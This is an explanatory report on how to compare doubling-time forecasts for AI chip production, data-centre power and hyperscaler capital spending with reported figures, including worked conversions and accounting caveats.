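# Growth in AI data-centre investment, chip production and electricity demand since 2023: how to compare doubling-time forecasts with reported figures

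## The quantities being tracked and what a doubling time means

Companies train and run AI models on specialised processors, called accelerators or AI chips, that do many calculations in parallel. Data centres house these chips in large groups and supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Spending on chips and data centres has risen steeply since 2023, and several forecasts of AI progress assume that the money, chips and power behind that progress double about once a year. This assumption is hard to check because analysts measure the build-out at different stages and in different units.

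Much of what a company spends on AI data centres is capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The money buys chips and somewhere to put them. The chips provide computing capacity, the number of calculations they can do each second, and the site draws electricity once it is running. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the inputs to AI, estimated in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that each gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion: $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the rest, including cooling and electrical equipment, the building shell, labour and land. A shortage at any stage can delay the ones after it. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes a simultaneous scramble for electricity, grid connections, manufacturing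 capacity, chips and capital.

Most accounts of the boom start in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, was shipping its new H100 chip by October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and about 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Revenue at Nvidia's data-centre division rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the next, according to figures that Epoch AI compiled. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told the trade publication CIO Dive that both capital spending and the capacity added each quarter had "ballooned" since ChatGPT's launch.

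### Units, flows and stocks

AI chips differ so much in computing power that a count of chips can mislead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents. It multiplies the number of chips by the ratio of the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second to the H100's. (8-bit operations are arithmetic on low-precision numbers, the format now common in AI.) Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The choice of unit affects growth rates as well as totals. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Their combined computing capacity grew faster, doubling over the same period, because the mix had shifted to more powerful chips.

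H100-equivalents are calculated from specifications on paper and don't account for memory or communication between chips, which matter a great deal for some work. Using a measure that includes both, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A flow is what a period adds, and a stock is what has piled up by a given date. Epoch AI estimates that the main chip designers sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which is a flow, and that cumulative sales had reached about 20 million, which is a stock. (More than half of the AI computing capacity in that total, in other words, went out the door in a single year.)

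The number of chips installed each year (the flow) and the total installed so far (the stock) can grow at quite different rates. Suppose the industry installs its first 1 million chips in one year, 2 million in the next and 4 million in the year after. The flow doubles each year, while the stock triples from 1 million to 3 million, then grows 2.3-fold to 7 million. The stock's growth would approach doubling each year only if this pattern continued. If installations instead stay at 4 million in the fourth year, the flow stops growing, but the stock still rises by 57%, from 7 million to 11 million.

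Capex and chip sales are flows, while installed computing capacity and the power capacity of the world's data centres are stocks. Electricity use is counted per year, like a flow, but it behaves much more like a stock because every chip still running draws power, no matter when its owner bought it. The distinction is sometimes unclear in published figures. For example, Epoch AI described total available computing capacity as growing about 3.3-fold a year, which sounds like a stock, but fitted that trend to the computing capacity sold each quarter.

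Gigawatts (GW) measure power at one moment, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy over time. One gigawatt drawn for all 8,760 hours of a year is 8.76 TWh. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is the New Carlisle campus that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, where the computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts (1.04 GW) in November 2026. At full load all year, that equipment would use about 9.1 TWh. But data centres do not necessarily run at full capacity all the time. At an average load of 70%, chosen only for illustration, the same equipment would use 6.4 TWh.

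This gap between capacity and use is one reason estimates of the world's data-centre electricity consumption disagree. As Our World in Data explains, S&P starts from installed capacity and has to assume how often operators use it, while the IEA tries to estimate more directly how much the equipment and cooling consume.

A data centre's power figure also depends on where it is measured. IT power feeds the computing equipment, while facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. At a site with 100,000 H100s, each with a maximum draw of 700 watts, the chips alone need 70 megawatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to include the servers' other processors, network switches and storage, a factor based on Nvidia's own H100 servers. That gives about 127 megawatts of IT power. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, so the whole site needs roughly 166 megawatts. On these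 assumptions the chips account for 42% of the total. Ostrovsky likewise states in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power or energy use to that of its IT equipment. It varies mostly with cooling, which takes about 7% of consumption at efficient hyperscale sites and over 30% at less efficient company-run ones, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Epoch AI assumes a peak ratio of about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has evidence about the particular site. At those ratios, comparing IT power in one year with facility power in the next would show growth of 20% to 40% at a site where nothing has changed.

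### From growth factor to doubling time

The annual growth factor is this year's value divided by last year's. A quantity that grows by a constant factor g every year stands at g^t times its starting value after t years. Setting g^t equal to 2 and solving for t gives ln 2 ÷ ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. In months:

**Doubling time = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g ≈ 8.32 ÷ ln g**

For growth of 50% a year, g is 1.5 and ln g is 0.405, so the doubling time is 8.32 ÷ 0.405, or about 20 months. If g is 2.5, ln g is 0.916 and the doubling time is about 9 months.

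| Annual growth factor | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) | Multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | 17% | 53.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 20.5 | 3.4 |
| 1.72 | 72% | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| 1.84 | 84% | 13.6 | 6.2 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 2.5 | 150% | 9.1 | 15.6 |
| 3.3 | 230% | 7.0 | 35.9 |

Doubling times exaggerate the differences in growth between slow series and understate them between fast ones. For example, a forecast with a seven-month doubling time implies more than twice as much of the quantity after three years as one with a nine-month doubling time, although the two sound similar.

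The formula can be rearranged as g = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months), which is useful for checking published figures. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the improvement in leading chips' energy efficiency as roughly 40% a year and also as a doubling about every 2.7 years. These figures don't match, because growth of 40% a year means doubling in about 25 months, while doubling every 2.7 years means growth of about 29% a year. The slower figure seems more accurate. According to the same overview, Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, or growth of about 32% a year.

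When the figures are several years apart, the annual growth factor is the end value divided by the start value, raised to the power of one over the number of years. According to OpenAI disclosures reported by Epoch AI, the company's computing fleet was about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. That is a 9.5-fold rise in two years, or a factor of 3.1 a year, which gives a doubling time of 7.4 months. This result is less precise than the decimal suggests, because a rounded 0.2 could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and that alone moves the doubling time between about 6.6 and 8.2 months.

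The choice of period matters at least as much as rounding, because a doubling time describes growth at a constant rate and AI hardware has not grown at one. Epoch AI found that quarterly chip sales since 2022 grew by a factor of 3.3 a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), which means doubling every 6 to 8 months. Its figure for the period since 2024 is about 2.5 a year, or doubling every 9 months. The longer period includes the surge of 2023, when the capacity added each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year. A forecaster who extends a trend starting in 2022 or 2023 is partly assuming that this surge will recur.

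These quantities grow at very different rates, even over similar periods. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* puts capex growth at 70% a year for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the companies that run the largest data centres (hyperscalers). At that rate, capex doubles about every 16 months. The trade publication Enlit, reporting on IEA analysis, says electricity demand in 2025 grew by 50% for AI-focused data centres and 17% for all data centres, which means doubling times of about 20 and 53 months. The 53-month figure is so long partly because it includes a large base of conventional data centres that do other work. The remaining differences can exist even if all the figures are correct.

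### How spending, capacity and power connect

Let S be spending on chips in a year, d the computing capacity that a dollar buys, and C the computing capacity bought. Let w be computing capacity per watt and P the power that the new chips need. Then:

**C = S × d**

**P = C ÷ w**

Substituting for C gives P = S × d ÷ w. Growth factors follow the same relations. The factor for computing capacity is the factor for spending times the factor for performance per dollar, and the factor for power is the factor for computing capacity divided by the factor for performance per watt.

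According to prices and ratings in Epoch AI's sales data, about $37 million buys either 1,480 H100s or 1,000 of Nvidia's later B200s, with each B200 counting as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The B200s provide 71% more computing capacity for the same money but need only about 16% more power.

S is chip spending, which is narrower than capex, so the two can grow at different rates if companies start putting a larger share of their budgets into land, buildings or power equipment. The watts in w and P must refer to the same thing, whether chips, IT equipment or whole facilities. Because w describes only the chips bought in that year, calculating the power needs of everything installed requires dividing by the average efficiency of all the chips in service. That average is lower than the efficiency of the newest chips because older, less efficient ones are still running. Chips may also wait months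 between delivery and being switched on. This delay doesn't affect the growth rate while growth is steady, but when growth speeds up or slows down, the change appears later in electricity figures than in sales figures.

Computing capacity should double faster than either spending or power as long as chips keep improving. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, which is a factor of 2.5 a year. Their power requirements and hardware costs doubled every year, according to Epoch AI's summary of the work. Dividing 2.5 by 2.0 gives an improvement of about 25% a year in both performance per dollar and performance per watt. Epoch AI notes that because these two have improved at roughly the same pace, the watts needed per dollar of chips have stayed about flat, and power has tended to follow chip spending.

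The largest individual sites show the same ordering, but with faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since the middle of 2024 the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven months. A forecast that computing capacity will double every nine months is therefore compatible with spending and power doubling every twelve months, and slower growth in electricity use alone is not evidence against it.

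## Forecasts that imply a doubling about every year

To test a forecast, a reader needs to know the quantity, the starting value, the growth rate and at least one date. The best-known forecasts of the AI build-out give all of these, but some are about the largest single AI system and others are about the world's total chips, spending or power. A company can double its biggest campus in a year while the world total grows much faster or slower, so the size of that campus can't be used to test a forecast of the world total.

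### The largest single systems

Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues published *Trends in AI Supercomputers* in April 2025. They collected data on about 500 systems from the start of 2019 to early 2025, using company announcements, Epoch AI's records of notable models and the Top500 list, a ranking of supercomputers whose owners choose to submit results. Each system had to occupy one campus, use AI chips and, when it started up, have at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer. They compared their total with estimates of chip production and sales, and calculated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The dataset contains about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it probably covers governments much better than companies.

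The growth rate for each measure is a constant rate fitted to only the 57 systems in this dataset that ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit performance when they first ran.

| Leading systems, 2019 to early 2025 | Annual growth factor (90% confidence interval) | Doubling time in months, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.5 (2.4–2.7) | 9.1 (8.4–9.5) |
| Number of chips | 1.6 (1.5–1.8) | 17.7 (14.2–20.5) |
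| Performance per chip | 1.6 (1.5–1.7) | 17.7 (15.7–20.5) |
| Power | 2.0 (1.6–2.2) | 12.0 (10.5–17.7) |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 (1.8–2.1) | 13.0 (11.2–14.2) |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 (1.25–1.43) | 28.4 (23.3–37.3) |

The growth in performance comes about equally from more chips and better chips. The power trend is the least certain, with an interval from a doubling every 10 or 11 months to one every year and a half. Where owners hadn't published a power figure, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from the number and type of chips. They also estimated many of the hardware costs, which exclude construction, and they expect those estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90% of cases. An error that inflates every cost by the same proportion doesn't change the growth rate.

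The estimated growth rate also depends on the start date. Several large machines from 2017 and 2018 lie well above the fitted line, but the data from those years were too thin to include. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, held the record in January 2019. Comparing it with Colossus, the xAI system that led in March 2025, gives performance growth by a factor of about 2.0 a year instead of 2.5, and power growth by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 2.0. The record also moves in jumps. The leading system drew 40 MW in both June 2022 and June 2024, and nine months later Colossus needed 300 MW. The result of checking the forecast against a single record-holder therefore depends mostly on which year is chosen.

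The extrapolation starts from Colossus, which has 200,000 chips and hardware costing $7 billion. If the trends continue, the leading system in June 2026 will have the performance of 500,000 H100s, need 600 MW and cost $14 billion. By June 2028 it will need 2 GW and cost $50 billion. By June 2030 it will have 2 million chips with the performance of 20 million H100s, need 9 GW and cost $200 billion, plus about $90 billion for the facility around it. The June 2026 figures correspond to one year's growth from Colossus, although the two dates are fifteen months apart. Growth over the full fifteen months at the stated rates would give about 630,000 H100-equivalents and 710 MW, so the published figures are slightly easier to meet than the trend implies. However, Pilz and colleagues note that using only company-owned systems, whose performance grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, would raise all the extrapolated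 values.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a steeper forecast for the largest training cluster. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4, which he puts at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, 10 MW and $500 million in 2022. He then extends the past growth of training compute, roughly half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 3.2 or a doubling about every seven months. He projects a cluster of about 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028, and 100 million H100-equivalents, 100 GW and more than $1 trillion in 2030.

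Aschenbrenner projects 11 times as much power at the largest site in 2030 as Pilz and colleagues do. His larger cluster accounts for about a factor of five. The rest comes from his assumption that each H100-equivalent needs 1 kW in every year, whereas in the extrapolation from Colossus this falls to 0.45 kW by 2030. He knew that chips would improve and describes his numbers as rough, but holding power per H100-equivalent constant makes total power grow exactly as fast as computing capacity, which hasn't been the historical pattern.

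A third estimate concerns single training runs, which companies can split across several sites. Epoch AI found that the power they need has grown 2.2-fold a year and now exceeds 100 MW for the largest. In the figures that Pilz and colleagues cite, compute per run grew faster than power, about 4.2-fold a year, because runs became 1.4 times as long and hardware 1.34 times as efficient each year. Dividing 4.2 by both factors gives 2.2. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) wrote with Epoch AI, forecasts 4–16 GW for the largest runs in 2030. The 9 GW from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* falls inside that range, but Aschenbrenner's 100 GW is far above it.

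### World totals

Aschenbrenner has a separate table for the whole world. He estimates that AI investment in 2024 was $100–200 billion, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue was heading for about $100 billion a year, Nvidia wasn't the only supplier, and close to half of data-centre spending goes on things other than chips. He then assumes that investment doubles each year, which is a guess ("let's say 2x/year"). He sets this rate below the growth rate of the largest cluster because he expects that cluster to take a rising share of the world's chips. TSMC, in the last column, is the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

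| Year | AI investment per year | Chips shipped per year (H100-equivalents) | Power as a share of US electricity production | Chips as a share of TSMC's current advanced output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | about $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | about 25% |
| 2028 | about $2 trillion | about 100 million | 20% | about 100% |
| 2030 | about $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | four times current output |

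The electricity column gives AI's worldwide use as a percentage of US production only to show its scale. Aschenbrenner doesn't expect all of the data centres to be in the US. He uses a figure of 4,250 TWh for annual US production, so 5% is about 213 TWh, or an average draw of 24 GW.

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) derives its growth rate from the supply chain. Dean wrote it as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes this part of the work as uncertain but informed. He forecasts that the world's stock of AI computing capacity will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. He expects chip performance per unit of silicon area to improve by a factor of about 1.35 a year and the total chip area produced to grow by a factor of about 1.65 a year,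 which multiply to about 2.2.

Dean's figure of 1.65 is based on two bottlenecks: advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and high-bandwidth memory, which is the stacked memory itself. TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity by a factor of 1.6 a year through 2026, and the memory maker SK Hynix projected a similar increase in demand. Dean expected both companies to beat their plans and roughly double capacity each year, after more than doubling it in 2024. He then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and need taller memory stacks, which gives about 1.65. Processor wafers weren't a constraint in his model, since AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023.

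Dean's year-by-year figures can look inconsistent with each other unless the reader keeps the quantities apart:

| End of year, or total for the year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Doubling time 2025–2027, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million | 10 months |
| Power for AI data centres | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW | 12 months |
| AI data-centre spending | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion | 18 months |

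Only the power figure doubles every year. Spending grows much more slowly because Dean expects the cost of owning an H100-equivalent to fall from $25,000 to $15,000 in those two years. The forecast mostly doesn't depend on the AI progress described elsewhere in *AI 2027*. AI-designed chips affect it only in 2027, when they raise average performance per unit of chip area to 2.4 times the H100's, instead of the 2.2 times that Dean's trend would give.

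RAND, an American research institute, published *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, by Pilz and two co-authors, in January 2025. The paper assumes that the supply of AI chips will keep growing exponentially. It forecasts that AI data centres worldwide would need 21 GW in 2025, 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Demand would therefore grow by a factor of 1.8 a year until 2027 and 1.7 a year after that, doubling every 14 months and then every 16 months. At a constant growth rate between 2025 and 2027, demand in 2026 would be about 38 GW. RAND also expected training at a single site to need up to 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to passages quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

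Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 is 24 GW of average use, Dean's is 29 GW of capacity and RAND's is 38 GW. These are closer together than one might expect from such different methods, but they aren't independent. Dean thanks Pilz and Lennart Heim, who both worked on the RAND paper, and everyone in this small field draws on the same few estimates of chip output.

### Revisions and newer forecasts

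The AI Futures Project has since lowered its forecast. Its 2025 version had AI capacity reaching 435 GW by 2030, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a 2026 projection that builds on the group's work. An earlier draft of that projection gives the group's newer figure as 300 GW, about 31% lower. The old figure looked high given Dean's expectation that wafer supply would slow chip production after 2027, since reaching 435 GW from 62 GW at the end of that year would require capacity to grow about 1.9-fold a year.

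Europe 2031 extends the revised curve by a year, to about 370 GW in 2031. In its forecast, annual growth in AI compute slows from 3.4x historically to about 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031. It starts from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026, twice Dean's figure for the end of 2025. The newer forecast therefore has slower growth from a higher base, and it doesn't imply less capacity than the old one for the next year or two. Over the whole period, forecast capacity doubles roughly every 17 to 20 months, depending on whether the 2031 figure is for the start or the end of the year.

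Growth is forecast to be slower than that in the United States as a whole and much faster at OpenAI. EPRI and Epoch AI estimated that US AI capacity could rise from about 5 GW in August 2025 to more than 50 GW by 2030, as Modern Power Systems reported, which means a doubling about every 18 months. OpenAI's internal forecast, according to Epoch AI, is for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that turns out to be 12 GW, its capacity will have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year from 1.9 GW in 2025, doubling every nine months. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026. Both companies have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole, so their plans are a poor guide to the world total.

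*AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026), from the market-research firm Structure Research, projects a 66-fold rise in world capacity from 2.3 GW in July 2026. That means doubling about every nine months if it happens by the end of 2030. But the 2.3 GW total can't cover the same things as Europe 2031's 30 GW, given that Amazon's New Carlisle campus alone has room for about 1 GW of computing equipment. Measured from 30 GW, reaching 150 GW in 2030 would mean doubling only about every two years, so the 66-fold figure mostly reflects how Structure Research defines an AI data centre.

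Forecasting platforms haven't yet provided much of a check on these numbers. In September 2025, Metaculus opened the question *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025), with possible answers ranging from below 15 million to above 200 million. A month later, nobody had entered a forecast.

### Why growth might slow, and the replies

Finance, chips and power are the limits that forecasters discuss most. CSIS, a Washington think tank, tests three growth scenarios against these limits in *The AI Power Surge*.

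Spending that keeps doubling soon exceeds any budget, but Aschenbrenner argues that revenue will keep up. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024, and he reasons that if it kept doubling at that rate, a large technology company could earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* similarly notes that AI labs' revenue has been tripling each year and would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if that trend continued.

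Aschenbrenner also points to past investment booms. Private British railway investment in the 1840s added up to about 40% of a year's GDP, and American telecoms companies spent nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001. These precedents make $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3% of US GDP, look possible, but they don't support his figure of $8 trillion for 2030. He equates $11 trillion with 40% of US GDP, so $8 trillion would be 29% of GDP in a single year, whereas the railways took a decade to reach 40%. He suggests that AI might by then have raised economic growth enough to pay for investment on that scale. The later figures in his table therefore depend on AI progress that the earlier ones don't require.

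The research firm Omdia forecast in August 2025 that growth in the market for AI data-centre chips was probably peaking, partly because custom chips were competing more strongly with Nvidia's and developers were using their hardware more efficiently. If buyers switch to cheaper chips, though, spending could fall short of a forecast even if computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, grows as predicted.

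Chip supply seems the more serious constraint on world totals after about 2027. Until then, chipmakers can shift capacity from phones and other products to AI. Aschenbrenner's table implies that this shift reaches its limit in 2028, when AI chips would need all of TSMC's current advanced output. Growth then depends on new factories, which take three to five years to build according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). TSMC had roughly doubled in size over the preceding five years, and Aschenbrenner thinks it would have to expand at least twice as fast. Dean expects annual growth in chip production to slow from a factor of 1.65 to about 1.25 after 2027. If chips still improved by a factor of 1.35 a year, the computing capacity produced each year would double about every 16 months, up from 10.

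Europe 2031 places the bottleneck earlier in the supply chain, in the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. It assumes about 700 of these machines by 2031, based on an estimate by the chip analyst Dylan Patel. From 2026 onwards, they could produce enough chips for 780–870 GW if they made only AI chips, or 390–430 GW if half of their time went to AI. The forecast of about 370 GW is just below the lower range, which leaves little room for yearly doubling to continue unless AI takes well over half of the machines' time.

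Chip supply also limits how much power data centres can use. London Economics International (2025), a consultancy, calculated that projected data-centre demand in the US would require more chips than the world's chipmakers could supply, after allowing for demand in other countries. It took this as evidence that developers request more power than they intend to use.

Aschenbrenner thinks the industry can overcome limits on chip supply by building more factories. He estimates that making hundreds of millions of AI chips a year would take dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each, and over $1 trillion in total with memory and packaging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a different answer that applies only to the largest AI companies, which can keep growing for a while by taking a bigger share of existing chips. Dean's forecast also relies on this. He expects the leading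 company's capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, with world capacity growing 2.25-fold and the company's share growing 1.5-fold. A company's share can't grow this fast for long, because one that starts with 20% of the world's capacity and raises its share by half each year would own all of it in four years.

Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint on the largest systems. They cited estimates that chip output would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year, in which case a 2-million-chip system would need between 1% and 27% of world production in 2030. They also judged a cost of $200 billion compatible with plans that companies had already announced. But 9 GW is the output of nine nuclear reactors, and they knew of no industrial site that used several gigawatts. They expected companies to respond by spreading training across several campuses, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly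 done. This eases the power constraint on single training runs but doesn't reduce total world demand, because the same chips draw the same power wherever they are.

Aschenbrenner thinks natural gas could supply even a 100 GW cluster. The cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year, and about $100 billion of power plants. He concedes that the turbines would be harder to get than the gas, and he blames permits, regulation and climate commitments for most of the delay. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* also finds that reforms to permitting and grid connection could free up a good deal of power if policymakers act quickly. The IEA is more cautious about the next few years and thinks bottlenecks have made the most aggressive scenarios less likely.

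### Checkpoints for 2026

Several of these forecasts give no value for 2026. For those, the table shows a value calculated by assuming constant growth between the nearest dates the forecaster covered. Doubling times are rounded to the nearest month.

| Forecast | Quantity | Implied doubling time (months) | Value for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Performance of the largest system | 9 | 500,000 H100-equivalents (June) |
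| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Power of the largest system | 12 | 600 MW (June) |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Hardware cost of the largest system | 13 | $14 billion (June) |
| Situational Awareness | Size of the largest training cluster | 7 | about 1 million H100-equivalents |
| Situational Awareness | Power of the largest training cluster | 7 | about 1 GW |
| Situational Awareness | World AI investment per year | 12 | about $500 billion |
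| Situational Awareness | World AI electricity use | 12 | 5% of US production, or about 24 GW on average |
| Dean | World stock of AI computing capacity | 10 | 40 million H100-equivalents (end of year) |
| Dean | World AI data-centre power | 12 | 29 GW (end of year) |
| Dean | World AI data-centre spending per year | 18 | $600 billion |
| RAND, as given by ITU | World AI data-centre power | 14 | about 38 GW (calculated) |
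| Europe 2031 | World AI data-centre power | 17–20 | about 30 GW (start of year) |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, as given by Modern Power Systems | US AI power capacity | 18 | about 8 GW (calculated) |
| OpenAI, as given by Epoch AI | OpenAI's own capacity | 9 | about 4.8 GW (end of year, calculated) |
| Structure Research | AI-focused data-centre capacity, narrowly defined | 9 | 2.3 GW (July) |

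## Capital spending by the largest technology companies

Spending is the easiest part of the build-out to check, because listed companies report it every quarter. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $416 billion on capex in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of their accounts, puts their combined guidance for 2026 at $720–740 billion. That would be growth of about 75%, or a doubling every 15 months. But each company decides which purchases and leases to include, and some of the largest commitments don't appear in capex.

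### From an order to a capex figure

When a company orders servers or signs a lease on an unfinished building, it discloses the amount as a commitment, separately from capex. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that hadn't begun and other obligations. The purchase commitments are more than four times the capex it expects for 2026, but they run over several years and also cover energy and inventory, so only part of them will become capex.

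Meta had almost $700 billion of commitments in July, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları teknoloji devlerini fiziksel varlık yarışına soktu* puts the off-balance-sheet obligations of all four companies at about $2.3 trillion in June, more than four times the figure a year earlier. It also gives a lower total of $1.65 trillion for the same four plus Oracle, so these sums depend heavily on what the analyst includes.

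Companies count servers in capex either when they receive them or when they pay for them. Microsoft includes equipment that it has received but not yet paid for, which a cash measure excludes until payment. By the end of 2025, Amazon had acquired more than $10 billion of infrastructure that it still had to pay for, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

Leases cause larger differences. If Microsoft took a finance lease on a data centre worth $10 billion, it would add the full amount to its capex in the quarter when the lease begins. Meta (2026) counts only principal payments, so it would add the same amount gradually over the life of the lease. According to Epoch AI, Alphabet and Oracle count only cash paid for property and equipment, so they would add nothing. If the contract were an operating lease, which accounting rules treat much like ordinary rent, none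 of these companies would include it in capex.

Joint ventures can keep a data centre out of a company's capex even when that company is the only intended user. Meta owns 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the sites from 2028 and 2029. Other investors cover the remaining 80%, or about $33 billion, which is almost half of Meta's capex for 2025. Fitzgerald says he doesn't know whether even Meta's 20% will appear in its capex. Meta also carries much of the risk in Louisiana, because it has guaranteed the other investors' returns in case it doesn't renew the lease.

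### Amazon and Microsoft under different definitions

Amazon's capex for 2025, including finance leases, was $134.7 billion, up 61%. Amazon calculates free cash flow using a narrower measure, purchases of property and equipment minus proceeds from sales and incentives. Its operating cash flow was $139.5 billion and its reported free cash flow was $11.2 billion, so these net purchases were $128.3 billion. They rose by a reported $50.7 billion, or 65%. The narrower measure gives a lower total but faster growth, with a doubling time of 16.6 months instead of 17.5.

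Amazon's capital spending covers warehouses, trucks and satellites as well as data centres. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $96.5 billion of the 2025 total, or 72%. Counting the whole total as data-centre spending therefore overstates Amazon's data-centre spending by almost $40 billion.

Microsoft's reported level of capital spending and its growth within a single year both depend on the measure used. The first three columns of figures below come from the company's earnings calls, and the last adds together cash payments and new finance leases, as Epoch AI does.

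| Microsoft, 2026 ($ billion) | Reported capex | Cash paid | New finance leases | Cash plus new leases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 31.9 | 30.9 | 4.7 | 35.6 |
| April–June | 41.0 | 35.8 | 5.6 | 41.4 |
| July–September | 45.2 | 39.4 | 7.4 | 46.8 |
| Nine months | 118.1 | 106.1 | 17.7 | 123.8 |

Between the first and third quarters, Microsoft's reported capex rose by 42%, its cash payments by 28% and the combined measure by 31%. Comparing one quarter's reported capex with another quarter's cash payments could give a very different growth rate.

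Comparisons are also complicated by fiscal years that differ from calendar years. Microsoft's fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, contained roughly $145 billion of capex, judging by its quarterly figures. Calendar 2026 should contain about $170 billion, or 17% more. Either figure can correctly be described as Microsoft's spending "in 2026". Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so its annual figures match calendar years even less closely.

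Accounting assumptions can also change the total without any change in investment. US rules generally treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's useful life. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease on a new building now covers 60% of its assumed life instead of all of it, so more of the company's future leases will be operating leases and stay out of capex. Microsoft lowered its capex guidance for calendar 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion for this reason alone and said its investment plans were otherwise the same. Expected growth from the 2025 total of $118 billion fell from 61% to 48%, and the doubling time rose from 17 months to 21.

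### Annual totals since 2023

When calculating growth rates, it is more important to define capital spending consistently from year to year than from company to company. The table therefore uses Fitzgerald's figures throughout, with AWS in place of Amazon as a whole. The 2023 and 2024 values are calculated from his 2025 totals and growth rates. The 2023 value for AWS is the least certain, because he says only that its spending doubled in 2024. All values are rounded.

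| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 92 | 74% | 15 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 84% | 14 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 56% | 19 |
| AWS | 27 | 53 | 97 | 81% | 14 |
| **Total with AWS only** | **128** | **221** | **378** | **71%** | **15** |
| Rest of Amazon | – | 30 | 38 | 26% | 36 |
| **Total with all of Amazon** | – | **251** | **416** | **66%** | **16** |

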